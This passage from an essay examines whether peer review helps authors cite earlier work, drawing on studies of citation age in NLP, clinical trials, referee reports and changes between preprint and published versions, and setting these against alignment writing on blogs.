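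Referees are unlikely to correct this habit if they share it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also found that 96 per cent of the 562 editorial board members at 15 leading journals worked in English-speaking countries. Critics call the alignment community insular for much the same reason, because its members mostly cite one another. Refereeing evidently does not prevent such insularity, which gives the visibility hypothesis some support. That support is limited because the researchers did not check whether any of the 93 articles repeated an argument already published in another language. They also leave open whether the insularity is justified, for example because the work in English is better.

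### Older papers in AI research

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers, who accuse newcomers to interpretability of reinventing their methods, have been debating their own neglect of older work. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62 per cent of the works these papers cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only 17 per cent were more than ten years old. In the philosophy journals, a similar share of citations, 61 per cent, spanned almost 17 years.

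"Citation amnesia" is the usual name for the tendency not to cite enough relevant work that is more than a few years old. In *Citation Amnesia* (2024), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues compared NLP with 20 broad fields between 1980 and 2023, using samples of at least 30,000 papers per field. For each paper, they averaged the number of years between its publication and that of each work it cited. The mean was 9.44 years in NLP, the lowest of any field they studied, compared with 9.63 in machine learning, 11.69 in philosophy and 14.90 in history.

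Wahle and colleagues also found that NLP's use of older work had fallen by 12.8 per cent since a peak in 2015, and machine learning's by 5.5 per cent. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, had argued that this happens in all fast-moving fields, not only NLP. A growing field has more new papers to cite, which may be one reason for the fall, but when Wahle and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, NLP's use of older work had still fallen by 10.4 per cent.

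The fall happened in a field that publishes largely through refereed conferences, so referees did not stop it. Wahle and colleagues suggest that referees may have contributed to it by favouring recent papers. They also suggest that preprint servers contributed by making new papers available immediately. If so, informal publishing would be partly responsible. They did not test either explanation. They also did not try to count how many relevant older papers authors had missed, because that would require experts to judge relevance.

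### Clinical trials on the same question

Medicine has ready-made lists of precedents, which philosophy and AI lack. A meta-analysis combines the results of clinical trials that addressed the same question, so the earlier trials in it are precedents for the later ones. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011) uses 227 meta-analyses, covering 1,523 trials, to calculate the share of earlier trials that each trial report cited, leaving out any published in the year before that report.

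The median report cited 21 per cent of the earlier trials it could have cited. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23 per cent cited none and another 23 per cent cited only one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were.

This is the closest thing to a rate of missed precedents, and it is poor for a field where refereeing is normal. It may exaggerate the neglect, since researchers could have considered earlier trials when planning their own without citing them, or could have cited a review that covered them. Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* that the share of trials citing at least one earlier systematic review rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 per cent from 2020 onwards.

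Citation habits can therefore improve substantially in a refereed field. But Jia and colleagues found no association between journals requiring authors to cite such reviews and authors citing them. This finding counts against the causal hypothesis, because a written rule is about the most direct demand for citations a journal can make. A referee's request to cite a particular missing paper may be more effective than a general rule.

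### What referees ask authors to cite

Referees often name papers that a submission failed to cite. Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers*, collected 76,143 referee reports on 21,598 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. They assumed that when a referee gave a full reference or a link to a paper, the authors had failed to cite it. By this measure, referees found missing citations in about 35 per cent of the papers, and those papers had an average of 2.5 each.

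However, only 12 per cent of the reports named any missing work. For most of the affected papers, only one referee mentioned the omission, though others may have noticed it. Wei Dai's argument for forums also relied on one well-read person, but forum users, unlike referees, have no obligation to read a post.

These referees were good at pointing out recent work by competitors, but they would probably not have sent an alignment researcher to Railton's or Sobel's decades-old arguments in moral philosophy. More than 60 per cent of the works they recommended were at most three years old, compared with no more than 40 per cent of the works authors had cited on their own. The referees recommended papers from NeurIPS and ICLR most often.

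Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, tracked what authors did with referees' advice, which Long and colleagues did not. The study covered 40 papers on public health, psychology and research integrity, in journals that publish their referees' reports. Of 1,430 comments by referees and editors, 69 recommended literature. Authors acted on 45 per cent of these, compared with 82 per cent of all comments. At least 13 of the 69 recommended the referee's own work, and authors accepted just over half of those.

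In another 43 comments, referees said that important background was missing. Authors made changes in response to 79 per cent of these comments, so they were more willing to fill a general gap than to cite a particular work that a referee had chosen. Sometimes they had good reason not to make a change, because referees also suggested topics outside the paper's scope.

### How much the reference lists change

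In Stephen's 40 papers, 17 per cent of all the references were new in the published version, and 7 per cent had been dropped since the preprint. Refereeing can also remove credit, since authors made a third of the deletions when shortening their text.

In *A study of referencing changes in preprint-publication pairs across multiple fields*, Akbaritabar, Stephen and Squazzoni (2021) matched 6,024 preprints with their published versions. Their database lacked more than half of the preprints' references, which made many old references look new, so the 98 pairs they checked by hand are more reliable. In those pairs, authors kept 87 per cent of the references, added 8 per cent and removed 4 per cent. Half of the additions came with changes to the background or the interpretation of the results, where an author would normally credit a precedent. The rest included references for methods and software,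 and corrections of mistakes. The researchers did not assess whether any of the new references was a precedent for the paper's main claim.

Philosophy papers might change more than these did. Akbaritabar and colleagues hand-checked no humanities papers, but they cite a study by Strang and Siler of 38 articles about organisations, in which the theoretical sections changed most and reference lists grew by an average of 26 per cent.

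The figures give a rough idea of how many references peer review could have added to Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter on machine ethics. If its list had grown at the rates in the two preprint studies, about 15 to 35 of its 186 references, across all subjects, would have been late additions. The chapter has more references than that to moral philosophy alone.

These comparisons miss the citations that authors add because they expect a referee to ask for them. Stephen's preprints went online an average of 23.5 days before submission, so their authors had probably written them with a journal in mind. Bloggers don't expect to be refereed. Refereeing could therefore affect citation considerably even if referees request few changes. Muehlhauser, who was more thorough when he wrote papers, may be an example.

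Referees do not reliably check even the references a paper includes. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 contained fabricated citations, though each had three to five referees. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found references to nonexistent works in nearly 300 papers from three NLP conferences held in 2024 and 2025. A missing reference is harder to notice than a fabricated one, which a referee can look up.

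### Comparing blogs with journals

*The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes how weak the evidence on refereeing still is. One analysis of 45 studies found an average correlation of 0.34 between two referees' ratings of the same manuscript, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The figure concerns overall ratings, but it suggests that whether an author hears about earlier work may depend heavily on which referees the editor chooses.

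Researchers also have no agreed standard for a good referee's report, and they have run few experiments. The best test would assign manuscripts at random to different kinds of review. Comparing journals with different review practices can mislead because the journals also differ in other ways, as MIRI and FHI did. Philosophy is especially hard to assess. In *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, Malički, Jerončić and colleagues found 67 studies of how manuscripts change, 43 of them only on health research, and little data from the arts and humanities.

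The existing measures for philosophy and AI can't substitute for a count of missed precedents. An author who overlooks Sobel's 1994 paper looks no more insular on Schwitzgebel and colleagues' measure, because the paper is in English. Spohn's 2003 paper was seven years old when MIRI published Yudkowsky's report on timeless decision theory. Adding a seven-year-old paper to a philosophy reference list with the usual average age of nearly 12 years would lower that average, making the list look more biased towards recent work.

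Journals also reject some of what people submit, while blogs have no similar filter. The preprint studies include only papers that a journal eventually accepted, so they leave out manuscripts such as the one Schwarz refereed. A comparison of all posts with all published papers would therefore partly measure how much journals reject.

Software may make a fairer comparison possible. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out a paper's main claims, rewords them in alternative academic terms, searches for earlier papers on the same subject and compares the full texts. The rewording would be useful for alignment writing, where an author may write "volition" where philosophers write "informed desires". Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 and report that it can find closely related papers that authors may overlook,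 but they do not say how often authors had overlooked such papers.

Someone could run such a search on forum posts and journal papers about the same problem, and ask philosophers to judge the results without telling them where each text appeared. The judges might still disagree. Doctors can usually tell whether two trials tested the same treatment, but Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky could not agree on whether the Sequences and Railton's work contained the same theory.
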